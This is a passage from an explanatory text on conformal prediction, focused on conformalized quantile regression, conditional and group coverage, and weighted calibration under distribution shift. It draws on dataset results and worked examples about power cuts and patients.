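Romano and colleagues began with a simulation in which the spread of the response varied with a single input and there were a few very large outliers. Constant-width intervals were 2.91 units wide, while CQR intervals averaged 1.99, and both had coverage of about 91 percent.

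They then compared methods on 11 datasets, including medical spending, bicycle hire, crime rates and concrete strength. Each result is an average over 20 random splits into 80 percent training data and 20 percent test data. The conformal methods used half of the training data for calibration. The nominal coverage level was 90 percent, and interval widths are relative to the mean absolute outcome in each dataset.

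| Method | Model | Mean width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-width conformal | Network | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Constant-width conformal | Forest | 2.24 | 90.0% |
| Scaled conformal | Network | 1.81 | 90.0% |
| Scaled conformal | Forest | 1.82 | 90.0% |
| CQR | Network | 1.40 | 90.1% |
| CQR | Forest | 1.41 | 90.3% |
| Uncorrected quantiles | Network | 1.49 | 88.5% |
| Uncorrected quantiles | Forest | 2.23 | 92.6% |

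The CQR networks produced intervals about 35 percent narrower than those of the constant-width networks. CQR had narrower intervals than both other conformal methods on 10 of the 11 datasets.

The scaled method is an older way to vary the width of the intervals. It trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors and divides each calibration error by that prediction. The second model learns from errors on the training set, which are too small if the first model has fitted the noise. For a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, these errors contain little information about where new errors will be large. Romano and colleagues argue that this forces a large overall correction and makes the intervals less adaptive. If the spread is the same everywhere, the second model only adds variability.

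CQR also gave narrower intervals than uncorrected quantile regression, even though the uncorrected models trained on twice as much data. This is partly because negative scores let CQR shrink intervals that are too wide. But the comparison was not entirely even, because Romano and colleagues tuned the quantile levels of the CQR forests by cross-validation and kept the uncorrected forests at 0.05 and 0.95. The tuning chose less extreme levels, and the correction then widened the resulting intervals.

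Crossing was rare, but sorting the crossed quantiles still reduced the mean width of the CQR networks from 1.40 to 1.35.

### A separate guarantee for each end

CQR controls the total share of outcomes that fall outside the interval, but not how many fall above it and how many below. With a 90 percent interval, 9 percent of outcomes could fall above it and only 1 percent below.

Romano and colleagues therefore also give a version that corrects each end separately. The correction for the lower end is the value of lower − y at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α/2)⌉, and the correction for the upper end is the value of y − upper at the same rank. The proof above applies to each end, so on average at most α/2 of outcomes fall below the interval and at most α/2 fall above it, which gives coverage of at least 1 − α.

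On the 11 datasets, this stronger guarantee increased the mean width of the network intervals from 1.40 to 1.58 (13 percent) and that of the forest intervals from 1.41 to 1.57. Anyone who needs only the upper bound can avoid this widening by fitting the 0.95-quantile alone and correcting it with the value of y − upper at rank ⌈0.95(n + 1)⌉.

Separate corrections can give narrower intervals than a common correction when a model's predictions are all too high or too low by a constant b. *Regression Conformal Prediction under Bias* (Cheung, Netherton and colleagues, 2024) proves that such an error can add up to 2|b| to the width under a common correction and adds nothing under separate ones. Suppose that both ends of every interval are 1 hour too high. Separate corrections move both ends down by 1 hour, so the width stays the same. A common correction moves the ends by equal amounts in opposite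 directions. It has to lower the lower end by up to 1 hour to include the short power cuts, so it must also raise the upper end by the same amount.

They illustrate this kind of error with CT scans for planning radiotherapy. When software reconstructed the scans from too few X-ray images, it consistently overestimated the volume of the right lung. They had only 19 patients for calibration, so rounding matters. They aimed for 85 percent coverage, allowing 7.5 percent of outcomes to fall outside the interval on each side. The formula for separate corrections gives a rank of 20 × 0.925 = 18.5, which rounds up to 19. This lowers the allowance to 5 percent on each side, so the interval has to cover at least 90 percent of outcomes instead of 85.

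Adding up the permitted misses also works for several outcomes at once. Bahmani predicts nine components of stress and corrects each one separately. Keeping the total miss rate for all nine below 10 percent allows each component a miss rate of only 1.1 percent, which requires at least 89 calibration cases.

### Corrections that depend on the input

CQR moves the ends by the same distance at every input. A correction of 0.4 hours is large for the town, where power cuts are short, and small for the rural site. One alternative, called CQR-r, divides the score by the width of the fitted interval:

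s = max(lower − y, y − upper) / (upper − lower)

It then moves each end by Q times the width. With accurate quantiles, the fitted 90 percent interval is 1.47 hours wide in the town and 4.42 hours at the rural site, so Q = 0.1 moves each end by 0.15 hours in the town and 0.44 hours at the rural site. Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb proposed another version, CQR-m, independently of CQR. It scales each end's correction by that end's distance from the predicted median.

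*A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) found that this scaling usually doesn't help. All three methods have the same coverage guarantee. If the fitted quantiles converge to the true ones and some further conditions hold, all three methods' intervals converge to the interval between the true conditional quantiles. Constant-width intervals generally don't when the spread varies. In simulations where only five of 100 inputs affected the outcome, plain CQR typically gave the narrowest intervals of the three.

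Their choice of quantile levels may matter more in practice. For a final coverage of 90 percent, they tuned the uncorrected model to cover about 80 percent in cross-validation. The corrected intervals were generally narrower than when they fitted the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles directly, probably because less extreme quantiles are easier to estimate, so their shape is more reliable.

### Interquantile and percentile methods

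CQR uses only two quantiles, which is a disadvantage when outcomes are skewed. *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (Guo, Luo and Zhou, 2026) fits many quantiles and uses the gaps between them. With 100 gaps, each should contain 1 percent of outcomes, so a narrow gap indicates that outcomes are dense there. For each calibration case, the method starts from the narrowest gap and repeatedly adds the narrower of the two neighbouring gaps until the interval contains the outcome. Its score is the number of gaps used. The score at rank k sets how many gaps to combine for a new case.

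Whole-number scores produce many ties, which push coverage slightly above the target. A refined version breaks the ties by the width of the last gap added. The table gives mean interval widths in simulations with 5,000 cases, half of them used for calibration. The last column gives results for an older method that searches a histogram of the predicted distribution for the shortest interval.

| Skewness | CQR | Interquantile | Interquantile with tie-breaking | Histogram |
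|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 5.95 | 5.90 | 5.72 | 5.63 |
| 1.71 | 5.44 | 5.11 | 4.87 | 4.79 |
| 2.70 | 5.35 | 3.78 | 3.64 | 3.39 |

All the methods covered 90 to 91 percent of outcomes. The tie-breaking version's intervals were about a third narrower than CQR's for strongly skewed outcomes, but only 4 percent narrower for mildly skewed ones. The histogram method gave the narrowest intervals throughout but took about 120 times as long as the tie-breaking version. As with Relaxed Quantile Regression, neither end of the interval can serve as a one-sided bound at a chosen level.

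*Conformalized Percentile Interval* (Zou, Zhu and Nan, 2026) starts from a model of the whole conditional distribution. For each calibration outcome, it computes the model's predicted probability of an outcome at or below that value. These percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is right and bunch together if it is wrong. The method picks a low and a high value from the sorted percentiles and converts them back into outcomes for the new input. The two ends can move independently, and the method can choose their starting levels to make the predicted interval as short as possible.

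The published formula sets the lower rank one too high. For example, 19 calibration percentiles create 20 gaps, counting those below the smallest and above the largest, and the percentile of a new outcome is equally likely to fall into any of them. The range from the smallest to the largest spans 18 gaps, which gives 90 percent coverage. For an equal-tailed interval, the formula starts from the second smallest instead, so the range spans 17 gaps and gives only 85 percent. Lowering the rank by one removes this shortfall, which is never more than 1/(n + 1), or a third of a percentage point with the 300 calibration cases in the main simulation.

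### When constant-width intervals are narrower

CQR's advantage depends on how well the model estimates the quantiles. In the main simulation by Zou and colleagues, with 2,000 training cases and noise whose size and shape both depended on the input, constant-width intervals were 0.78 units wide and covered 91 percent of outcomes, while CQR intervals averaged 0.92 units and covered 90 percent. The fitted quantiles did not capture how the noise varied with the input, so CQR covered too many outcomes where the noise was small and fewer than 80 percent where it was large. Constant-width intervals also covered too many outcomes where the noise was small and too few where it was large.

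The results on real data were mixed. The table gives the mean widths of 90 percent intervals on six datasets, each in its own units. Coverage was between 88 and 92 percent in every case.

| Dataset | Constant width | CQR | Percentile method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 15.34 | 12.42 | 11.03 |
| Computer performance | 21.75 | 10.62 | 8.68 |
| Abalone | 8.61 | 8.52 | 7.96 |
| Concrete strength | 34.50 | 31.35 | 20.82 |
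| Car fuel economy | 19.77 | 20.21 | 18.38 |
| Crime rates | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

CQR did worse than constant-width intervals on fuel economy and crime rates, and only slightly better on abalone. The percentile method produced the narrowest intervals on all six datasets, but it used a different kind of network, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from the correction.

Mean width can also favour the wrong method. In the cloud study by Simm and colleagues, constant-width intervals had the smallest mean width for all six rates. For the freezing of rain, they were narrower by a factor of roughly 1,000. The rates span several orders of magnitude, and most are tiny. For the rate at which cloud droplets merge into raindrops, the constant-width intervals covered nearly all of the small values but far fewer than 90 percent of the large ones. CQR covered about 90 percent at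 every size. Measuring coverage by outcome size is a demanding test, because even perfect quantile intervals tend to miss the most extreme outcomes. Simm and colleagues recommend CQR when large values matter most, despite its greater mean width.

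## Coverage for subgroups and individual cases

Suppose a model's 90 percent intervals cover every outcome in the easiest 80 percent of cases but only half in the hardest 20 percent. Average coverage is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 percent, so the marginal guarantee holds, even if the hard cases are the patients for whom a doctor most needs a reliable range. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) warns that prediction sets can reach 90 percent marginal coverage by covering only the straightforward cases.

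A marginal guarantee limits how common such failures can be. If the miss rate averages at most α across all cases, then the share of cases with a miss rate of t or more is at most α/t, because a larger share would by itself push the average above α. This is Markov's inequality, which *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) applies to conformal intervals. With α = 0.1, at most 20 percent of cases can have coverage of 50 percent or less, so the example reaches the limit for that level of coverage. The intervals could miss every time for up to 10 percent of cases.

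### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Vladimir Vovk in 2012 and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014 proved that if a method makes the stronger guarantee of at least 1 − α coverage at almost every input, for every possible data distribution, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input value that has probability zero. When inputs are continuous, every value has probability zero, so the expected length is infinite almost everywhere.

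To see why, suppose a method guarantees 90 percent coverage and one input is the exact age of a power line. A buyer has records of 1,000 power cuts and wants an interval for a line aged 25 years. Some band of ages around 25 is so narrow that only one power cut in a million falls inside it. The chance that the records contain even one cut from this band is at most 0.1 percent.

A second grid could be identical to the first except inside the band, where the lengths of power cuts are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 hours. The guarantee must hold on this grid too, so the intervals inside the band must average at least 900 hours. But the method uses only the records, and at least 99.9 percent of the time they contain nothing that distinguishes the two grids. Its intervals inside the band on the first grid must therefore average at least 899 hours, even if no power cut there lasts more than a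 day.

The 1,000-hour range was arbitrary. A range of a million hours would raise the minimum length a thousandfold, and the range has no upper limit, so the expected length must be infinite.

The argument fails if input values recur. For example, if the only input is whether a site is in the town or the countryside, the records contain many cuts from each, and a method can guarantee coverage for both. The argument also fails if the analyst assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the inputs, which would rule out the second grid. That assumption may well be reasonable, but a guarantee that relies on it is not distribution-free.

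### Asking only for large groups

A weaker goal is to have the stated coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, whatever defines the group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, showed that ordinary conformal prediction can achieve this by using a stricter level. If the overall miss rate is at most αδ, then for any group with a share of at least δ

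αδ ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and in group) ≥ δ × P(miss, given in group)

Dividing by δ shows that the group's miss rate is at most α. For 90 percent coverage in every group that makes up a tenth of the population, the intervals need marginal coverage of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99 percent.

The table shows the downside of this for power cuts whose lengths do not depend on the inputs and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour.

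| Smallest protected group | Marginal coverage needed | Fewest calibration cases | Narrowest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 90% | 9 | 0 to 2.30 h |
| Half of all cases | 95% | 19 | 0 to 3.00 h |
| One in 10 | 99% | 99 | 0 to 4.61 h |
| One in 100 | 99.9% | 999 | 0 to 6.91 h |

Protecting every tenth of the population doubles the width, although the original intervals already had 90 percent coverage at every input.

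Barber and colleagues also proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better when the inputs are continuous. Because no input repeats, a finite sample cannot rule out that each outcome is fully determined by its input. The inputs at which the intervals miss could then all belong to one group. If the intervals missed in 5 percent of all cases, those cases and another 5 percent would form a group with a tenth of the population and only 50 percent coverage. Keeping that group's miss rate at 10 percent requires an overall miss rate of 1 percent.

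Few patients would care about coverage in such an artificial group, whose members have nothing in common except a wrong prediction. Barber and colleagues therefore considered restricted families of groups, such as groups of patients within some distance of a given patient. Their method calibrates on every large enough group that contains the new case and uses the widest of the resulting intervals. It can give useful intervals if the family is simple enough for the amount of data, but *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes it as computationally intensive and overly conservative.

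### Separate calibration for groups named in advance

The simplest achievable guarantee applies to a fixed set of non-overlapping groups. The analyst splits the calibration set by group and computes each group's correction from its own scores. The ranking argument then applies within each group, so each has coverage of at least 1 − α. Vovk and colleagues called this Mondrian conformal prediction.

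In the two-site example, a single shared correction gave 98 percent coverage for the town and 82 percent for the rural site. Calibrating the sites separately gives corrections of 0.65 hours for the town and 1.95 hours for the rural site, with 90 percent coverage at both. The mean interval width also falls from 2.88 to 2.61 hours, because the town's intervals are no longer much too wide.

Each group needs at least nine calibration cases of its own for a 90 percent interval, and far more for stable coverage. This limits how finely an analyst can divide the inputs. Splitting each of ten inputs into a high and a low half creates 1,024 groups, which need at least 9,216 calibration cases even if the cases are spread evenly.

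Rare groups are often the ones at highest risk. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that marginal intervals for forecasts of Alzheimer's progression covered too few outcomes for high-risk patients, including carriers of the APOE4 gene variant. Average coverage hid this shortfall because patients whose progression was easy to predict had more coverage than necessary. Combining calibration by group with pooling across small groups restored the stated coverage for most high-risk groups. It failed for the rarest groups, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases, and for some combinations of risk factors that were both extremely rare and prone to extreme outcomes.

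### Overlapping groups and multiaccuracy

A patient can belong to several groups at once, such as people over 65 and people with diabetes. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups by writing conditional coverage in another form. Let I be 1 if the interval covers the outcome and 0 if it does not. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at essentially every input if and only if

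E[f(X) × (I − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f of the inputs

No method can satisfy this condition for every f, so the analyst chooses a smaller class of functions. The condition is marginal coverage if f is 1 everywhere, and coverage within a group if f is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. Other non-negative functions describe populations with a different mix of inputs, such as one where older patients are more common. Computer scientists call this kind of condition multiaccuracy.

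The method fits a quantile regression to the calibration scores, using the chosen functions as inputs, and so replaces the single number Q with a threshold that varies with x. As in full conformal inference, the fit includes the new case with a guessed score. The prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at or below the fitted threshold. If the only function is a constant, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

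The guarantee follows from the slope of the pinball loss. At the minimum, changing the threshold for one group cannot reduce the loss, so a share 1 − α of that group's scores must lie below the threshold, apart from scores exactly on it. The new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases and has the same influence on the fit, so it has the same chance of lying below. For continuous scores, coverage in each group is between

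1 − α and 1 − α + (number of groups) / [(n + 1) × (group's share)]

With ten groups and 2,000 calibration cases, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 2.5 percentage points in a group that makes up a fifth of the population. For a group that makes up a twentieth, the limit is 10 points, so the formula no longer rules out intervals that cover virtually everyone in the group. A randomised version has coverage of exactly 1 − α in every group, but its bounds vary with the random draw. Gibbs and colleagues later addressed this problem with a fixed threshold.

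An earlier method by Jung and colleagues fits the same quantile regression without the new case. In simulations, its coverage fell noticeably below the target when there were 5 to 10 groups per 100 calibration cases, while the coverage of Gibbs and colleagues' method stayed close to the target.

Gibbs and colleagues also tested their method on crime rates in American communities, using 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. They aimed for 90 percent coverage overall and after weighting communities by the share of residents who were Black, white, Hispanic or Asian. Over 200 random splits, their method reached the target overall and under all four weightings, while split conformal prediction reached it only overall. Coverage also improved in the communities with the highest share of each group, although the method did not explicitly guarantee coverage there.

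Richer classes of functions need a penalty to prevent overfitting, and the penalty makes coverage inexact. One such class is built from smooth functions centred on individual cases. For this class, the analyst can use the fitted model to estimate the resulting coverage error, and so estimate coverage near a particular community even where the method can't guarantee 90 percent.

The analyst still has to choose the functions in advance. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), this requires knowing precisely which differences between populations will matter, and the stronger guarantee can make prediction sets larger. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the choice to overlapping groups that depend on the outcome as well as the inputs.

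Guarantees for overlapping groups also do not extend to their intersections, so an analyst who needs a guarantee for an intersection, such as old men, has to define it as a separate group. Suppose a quarter of patients fall into each combination of old or young and male or female. If coverage is 80 percent for old men and young women and 100 percent for young men and old women, every group defined by age or sex alone has exactly 90 percent coverage.

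### Calibration near the new case

A localised method gives more weight to calibration cases whose inputs resemble those of the new case, instead of defining groups. A bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. When h is large, all cases count about equally and the method becomes ordinary split conformal prediction. Reducing h means the correction can follow local changes in the errors, but it depends on fewer cases.

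Weighting calibration cases by their distance from the new input invalidates the ranking argument. Leying Guan showed that marginal coverage can then be arbitrarily high or low, and proposed adjusting the level to restore the guarantee. In *Conformal prediction with local weights*, Hore and Barber (2023) proposed another remedy, randomly localised conformal prediction, which draws a random point near the new input and weights the calibration cases by their distance from that point. Given the drawn point, the new case follows the distribution of the calibration cases reweighted in exactly this way, so marginal coverage is at least 1 − α.

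Angelopoulos and colleagues prefer this version for theoretical work because it also has a simple local guarantee, whereas the older versions need strong technical conditions. Suppose that the method gives equal weight to all cases within distance h of the random point and none to the rest. In any ball of radius r around a chosen input, coverage is at least 1 − α minus the share of the ball's cases that lie within 2h of its edge. If cases are spread evenly over d inputs, that share is

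1 − (1 − 2h/r)^d

For patients within 5 years of a given age, a bandwidth of 0.1 years guarantees 86 percent coverage. With five inputs and the same ratio of bandwidth to radius, the guaranteed coverage is only about 71 percent.

Even one input can require a lot of data. If 2,000 calibration patients are spread evenly over 50 years of age, a window of 0.1 years on either side contains about eight of them. A finite 90 percent interval requires at least nine, so more than half of the intervals would be infinite. Widening the window to 0.5 years on either side raises the number to about 40 patients, but it lowers the guaranteed coverage to 70 percent.

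Actual coverage can be much better than this worst case. Hore and Barber simulated data with a single input, 2,000 calibration cases, and noise that varied with the input. At small bandwidths, their intervals widened and narrowed with the noise and had fairly even coverage, although they were too wide at rare input values. Guan's adjusted method also had correct marginal coverage but was more conservative at those values. At large bandwidths, all the methods gave intervals of nearly constant width.

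Random localisation can give different intervals in two runs on the same patient, which is a drawback in practice. Most of its guarantees also average over the random draw. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (Conrad, Isaev and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds for the set a user receives, assuming that the distribution of scores changes smoothly with the inputs. The bounds have one term that grows with the bandwidth and another that shrinks as the calibration set grows.

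### Limiting how unevenly errors fall

A marginal guarantee limits the average of the miss rate m(x) and ignores how it varies. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, propose limiting a different summary, the L^k norm:

(average of m(x)^k)^(1/k)

For k = 1 this is the ordinary average. As k grows, high miss rates count for more, and in the limit only the highest one matters. Lee and Ren focus on k = 2, the root mean square.

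In the example of easy and hard cases, the miss rate is 0 for 80 percent of cases and 0.5 for the rest. The average miss rate is 0.1, but the root mean square is √(0.2 × 0.25), or about 0.22, so these intervals would violate a root-mean-square limit of 0.1. A miss rate of 0.1 at every input would meet the limit exactly. The limit also tightens the bound from Markov's inequality, since at most α²/t² of cases can have a miss rate of t or more. With α = 0.1, at most 4 percent of cases could have coverage of 50 percent or less, compared with 20 percent under the marginal guarantee.

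The impossibility theorem still applies, so Lee and Ren replace the miss rate at an exact input with a weighted average, for example over a neighbourhood around it. Their method controls the norm of these averages in finite samples and for any distribution, if the cases are drawn independently from it. Averaging over a wide neighbourhood can still hide differences between the cases inside it, but a narrow one contains few calibration cases.

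Lee and Ren tested the method in simulations and on the Abalone dataset of shellfish measurements. The method controlled the averaged miss rates tightly and also kept miss rates at individual inputs low. Where ordinary conformal intervals already had even coverage, the new intervals were about as wide, despite the stricter target.

### Better quantiles and uncertainty-aware CQR

All these methods change the calibration step. A better fitted model can also bring CQR closer to conditional coverage, although CQR guarantees only marginal coverage. If the fitted quantiles equal the true conditional quantiles, the interval between them already covers a share 1 − α of outcomes at every input. The score is then zero or less with probability 1 − α at every input, so no input needs a correction. Under suitable conditions, coverage at each input therefore approaches 1 − α as the fitted quantiles converge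 to the true ones.

*A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, 2026) splits the error in conditional coverage into three parts, which come from estimating the score, from the limited calibration set, and from differences in the score's distribution between inputs. More data reduce the first two. The third disappears for CQR with accurate quantiles but generally remains for constant-width intervals. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as data accumulate, the coverage of constant-width intervals at each input settles at a fixed value that need not be 1 − α. In the power-cut example, the gap between the town and the rural site would remain however many cuts the buyer recorded.

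This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because no method can estimate quantiles accurately for every distribution from a finite sample. With limited data, CQR's errors tend to concentrate where training cases are scarce. The fitted interval may be far too narrow there and nearly right elsewhere, so a uniform correction cannot suit both regions.

Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*, make the correction larger where the quantile estimates are less certain. They train an ensemble of quantile models, for instance on different random subsets of the data. Their first version, UACQR-S, averages the ensemble's estimates for each end of the interval, then moves that end by t times their standard deviation, with t chosen using the calibration set. CQR-r instead scales the correction by the interval width, which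 mainly reflects noise in the outcomes. If a group of patients has very similar outcomes but is poorly represented in the training data, CQR-r would give it a small correction when it needs a large one.

The second version, UACQR-P, sorts the ensemble's estimates and uses the calibration set to choose a position in the list. Suppose five models estimate the upper end at 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 hours for a site with many records, and at 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 3.0 and 4.5 hours for a site with few. If calibration selects the fourth position, the upper end is 3.1 hours at the first site, 0.1 hours above the median estimate, and 3.0 hours at the second, 1 hour above the median. The ranking argument applies to both versions, so they have the same marginal guarantee as CQR.

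In a simulation with 100 cases and a neural network that overfitted, CQR and CQR-r covered far too few outcomes where data were scarce and too many elsewhere. Both new versions had roughly even coverage of close to 90 percent.

The gains were smaller on real data. Rossellini and colleagues compared the methods on nine datasets using the interval score, which penalises both width and misses. UACQR-P had the best (lowest) score on seven datasets, between 1 and 9 percent below CQR's, while UACQR-S was almost indistinguishable from CQR. The models were quantile forests, which often have nearly correct coverage before any correction, so there was little to gain from distributing the correction better. The interval score also doesn't measure conditional coverage directly. Both versions of UACQR rely on disagreement within the ensemble, which is only a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

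### How much a marginal guarantee is worth

Barber and colleagues argue that marginal coverage is not enough for an individual patient. A doctor's 95 percent ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still achieve 95 percent coverage overall, if they were right often enough for older patients. The accurate ranges for older patients would not help the younger ones. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about automated decisions in general, since the consequences of an error usually fall on one person.

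*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) raises a second objection, questioning the clinical relevance of a guarantee that averages over calibration sets. It recommends the stricter guarantee for one particular calibration set, but argues that this can also fail to be meaningful in practice.

Still, the marginal guarantee holds for any model, however poor, and for any number of calibration cases, which is true of few other safeguards for neural networks. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes marginal coverage as a compromise, because anything stronger is hard to achieve, and attributes part of the problem to people who mistakenly apply the 90 percent to one specific prediction set. The guarantee is most relevant to someone who bears the total of many errors, such as a company budgeting for failures across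 thousands of sites. Even that company has a reason to want a stronger guarantee, since batteries matched to each site cost less than a uniform battery that meets the target only on average.

The critics are right that marginal coverage guarantees nothing for individual patients, but this is a stronger argument against relying on marginal coverage alone than against having it. Calibrating separately for named groups is a workable compromise when each group has enough calibration cases. With only a marginal guarantee, a doctor can tell a patient that 95 percent of such ranges contain the true value across all the clinic's patients. With separate calibration by age, the doctor could say the same about patients in that person's age group. Neither statement gives the probability for that one patient, which could be very different from 95 percent for a 24-year-old with a rare condition.

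## Coverage when the data change over time

Conformal corrections assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose that power cuts in the calibration set follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour, so a correct 90 percent interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00 hours. The grid then deteriorates, and the cuts become longer and more variable. The model still receives the same inputs, so its interval still runs from 0.05 to 3.00 hours.

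| Mean and standard deviation after the change | Interval width | Coverage | Cuts longer than the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 h (no change) | 2.94 h | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.25 h | 2.94 h | 86.9% | 9.1% |
| 1.50 h | 2.94 h | 83.1% | 13.6% |
| 2.00 h | 2.94 h | 75.1% | 22.4% |

When the spread doubles, a battery sized to the upper end of the prediction interval runs out more than four times as often as planned, and users can't detect this from the model's output.

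Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, note that ordinary conformal intervals keep coverage of at least 1 − α minus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For exponential distributions with means of 1 and 2 hours, the distance is 0.25, so a 90 percent interval is guaranteed only 65 percent coverage.

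### Changes in the inputs and changes in the outcomes

In this example, the same inputs began to produce different outcomes. The mix of inputs can also change while the distribution of outcomes at each input stays the same, for instance when a company moves more of its equipment to rural sites. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

Covariate shift affects average coverage only if coverage differs between inputs. The constant-width intervals for the two sites covered 98 percent of power cuts in the town and 82 percent at the rural site. Average coverage was 90 percent when each site had half of the cuts, but it falls to 85 percent if the rural share rises to 80 percent. Intervals with 90 percent coverage at each site would keep 90 percent average coverage under any mix of the two sites. Accurate conditional quantiles therefore protect against covariate shift, but not against a change in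 how outcomes depend on inputs.

New inputs are enough to detect covariate shift, but detecting a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes also requires known outcomes.

### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for a change in the inputs by giving more weight to calibration cases of the kinds that have become more common. The weight w(x) is a density ratio, which is how common input x is among new cases divided by how common it is among calibration cases. For a new case with input x, calibration case i receives the share

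pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

of the total weight. The new case's own share, with w(x) in the numerator, goes to a score of infinity. The correction Q is the smallest score at which the running total of the shares reaches 1 − α. If all weights are equal, this is the usual rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

To prove coverage, suppose we see all n + 1 cases without knowing which is the new one. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new case. Under covariate shift, each case's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight, so the new score is at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α.

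The rural site's share of cases rises from 50 to 80 percent and the town site's falls from 50 to 20 percent, so rural cases get a weight of 1.6 and town cases get 0.4. With plenty of data, weighting raises the correction for the constant-width intervals from 1.44 to 1.66 hours, which restores 90 percent coverage overall. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a similar two-group illustration to show why an unweighted quantile is too low when the group with larger errors becomes more common.

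With few calibration cases, a single one can greatly change the interval. In the earlier CQR example with 19 calibration cases, the two largest scores were 0.4 and 1.5 hours, and Q was 0.4 hours. Suppose that 10 of those cases are rural, including the one with the largest score, and that the new case is rural too. The total weight is 9 × 0.4 + 11 × 1.6 = 21.2. The scores of 1.5 and infinity together have a weight of 3.2, or 15 percent of the total, so Q rises to 1.5 hours. If the case with the largest score were from the town instead, the two scores would have 9.4 percent of the total weight, and Q would stay at 0.4 hours.

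Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test cases to shift two of the five inputs and averaged over 5,000 random splits. At a nominal level of 90 percent, unweighted intervals covered 90.2 percent of outcomes without the shift and 82.2 percent with it. Weighting by the true density ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8 percent.

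Coverage varied more between splits with the weights, because unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the calibration set. A common measure is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 calibration cases divided equally between the two sites, the effective number of cases is 735. Tibshirani and colleagues found that coverage varied by almost the same amount with weighted calibration under a shift as with unweighted calibration on unshifted data with only the effective number of cases.

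### Estimated weights and dominant cases

The density ratio is usually unknown, but one can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives x a probability p of being a new input, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This method needs no outcomes from the new period. On the wing data, weights from logistic regression and from random forests both gave average coverage of 91.0 percent. The forests sometimes estimated p as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues restricted p to between 0.01 and 0.99. Some of the forest-weighted intervals were still much longer than the others.

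The weights are easier to estimate if the shift acts through only a few variables. If two hospitals have different proportions of men and women, but patients of the same sex are alike at both, the weights depend only on those proportions, however many other measurements the model uses.

Errors in the weights can reduce coverage by up to the average absolute difference between the estimated and true weights, according to a 2021 result by Lei and Candès that Wang and Goel cite. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) expresses this loss of coverage as a distance between the true distribution of new cases and the distribution implied by the estimated weights. But *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that estimated weights can give less variable results than the true ones when the calibration inputs are also used to estimate the weights.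 This is probably because such weights also correct for chance imbalances in the calibration set.

Even correct weights can cause problems when a few are very large. Wang and Goel describe a shift in which a small share of new cases moves into a tiny region of the input space. Suppose the region holds one in 10,000 calibration cases and 5 percent of new cases move there. The weight is then about 501 inside the region and 0.95 elsewhere. About one in ten calibration sets of 1,000 cases would include a case from the region. That case would hold 35 percent of the total weight and reduce the effective sample size to about 8. If its score were low, coverage elsewhere would fall to about 85 percent. If its score were the highest, it would set the width of every interval. Ignoring the shift would lower coverage by at most 5 percentage points, because the total variation distance is only 0.05.

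To keep any single case from dominating, Wang and Goel estimate the weights with a ceiling B. They then estimate how much weight the ceiling removes and raise the target coverage by that amount, plus a margin for estimation error. In the example, a ceiling of 20 removes about 4.8 percent of the weight, so the target rises from 90 to at least 94.8 percent. This makes the intervals wider than most cases need.

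One test of this used photographs from wildlife cameras. The model had to identify which of 182 species was shown, and it gave a set of candidates instead of an interval. The calibration photographs came from 20 locations and the test photographs from 20 others. The target coverage was 80 percent. Over 30 trials, the average coverage of unweighted sets was too low, while weighted sets came close to the target with or without a ceiling. Coverage varied least with the ceiling, but ceilings of 40 and 80 were too high and led to significant undercoverage.

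### Limits for CQR under a known shift

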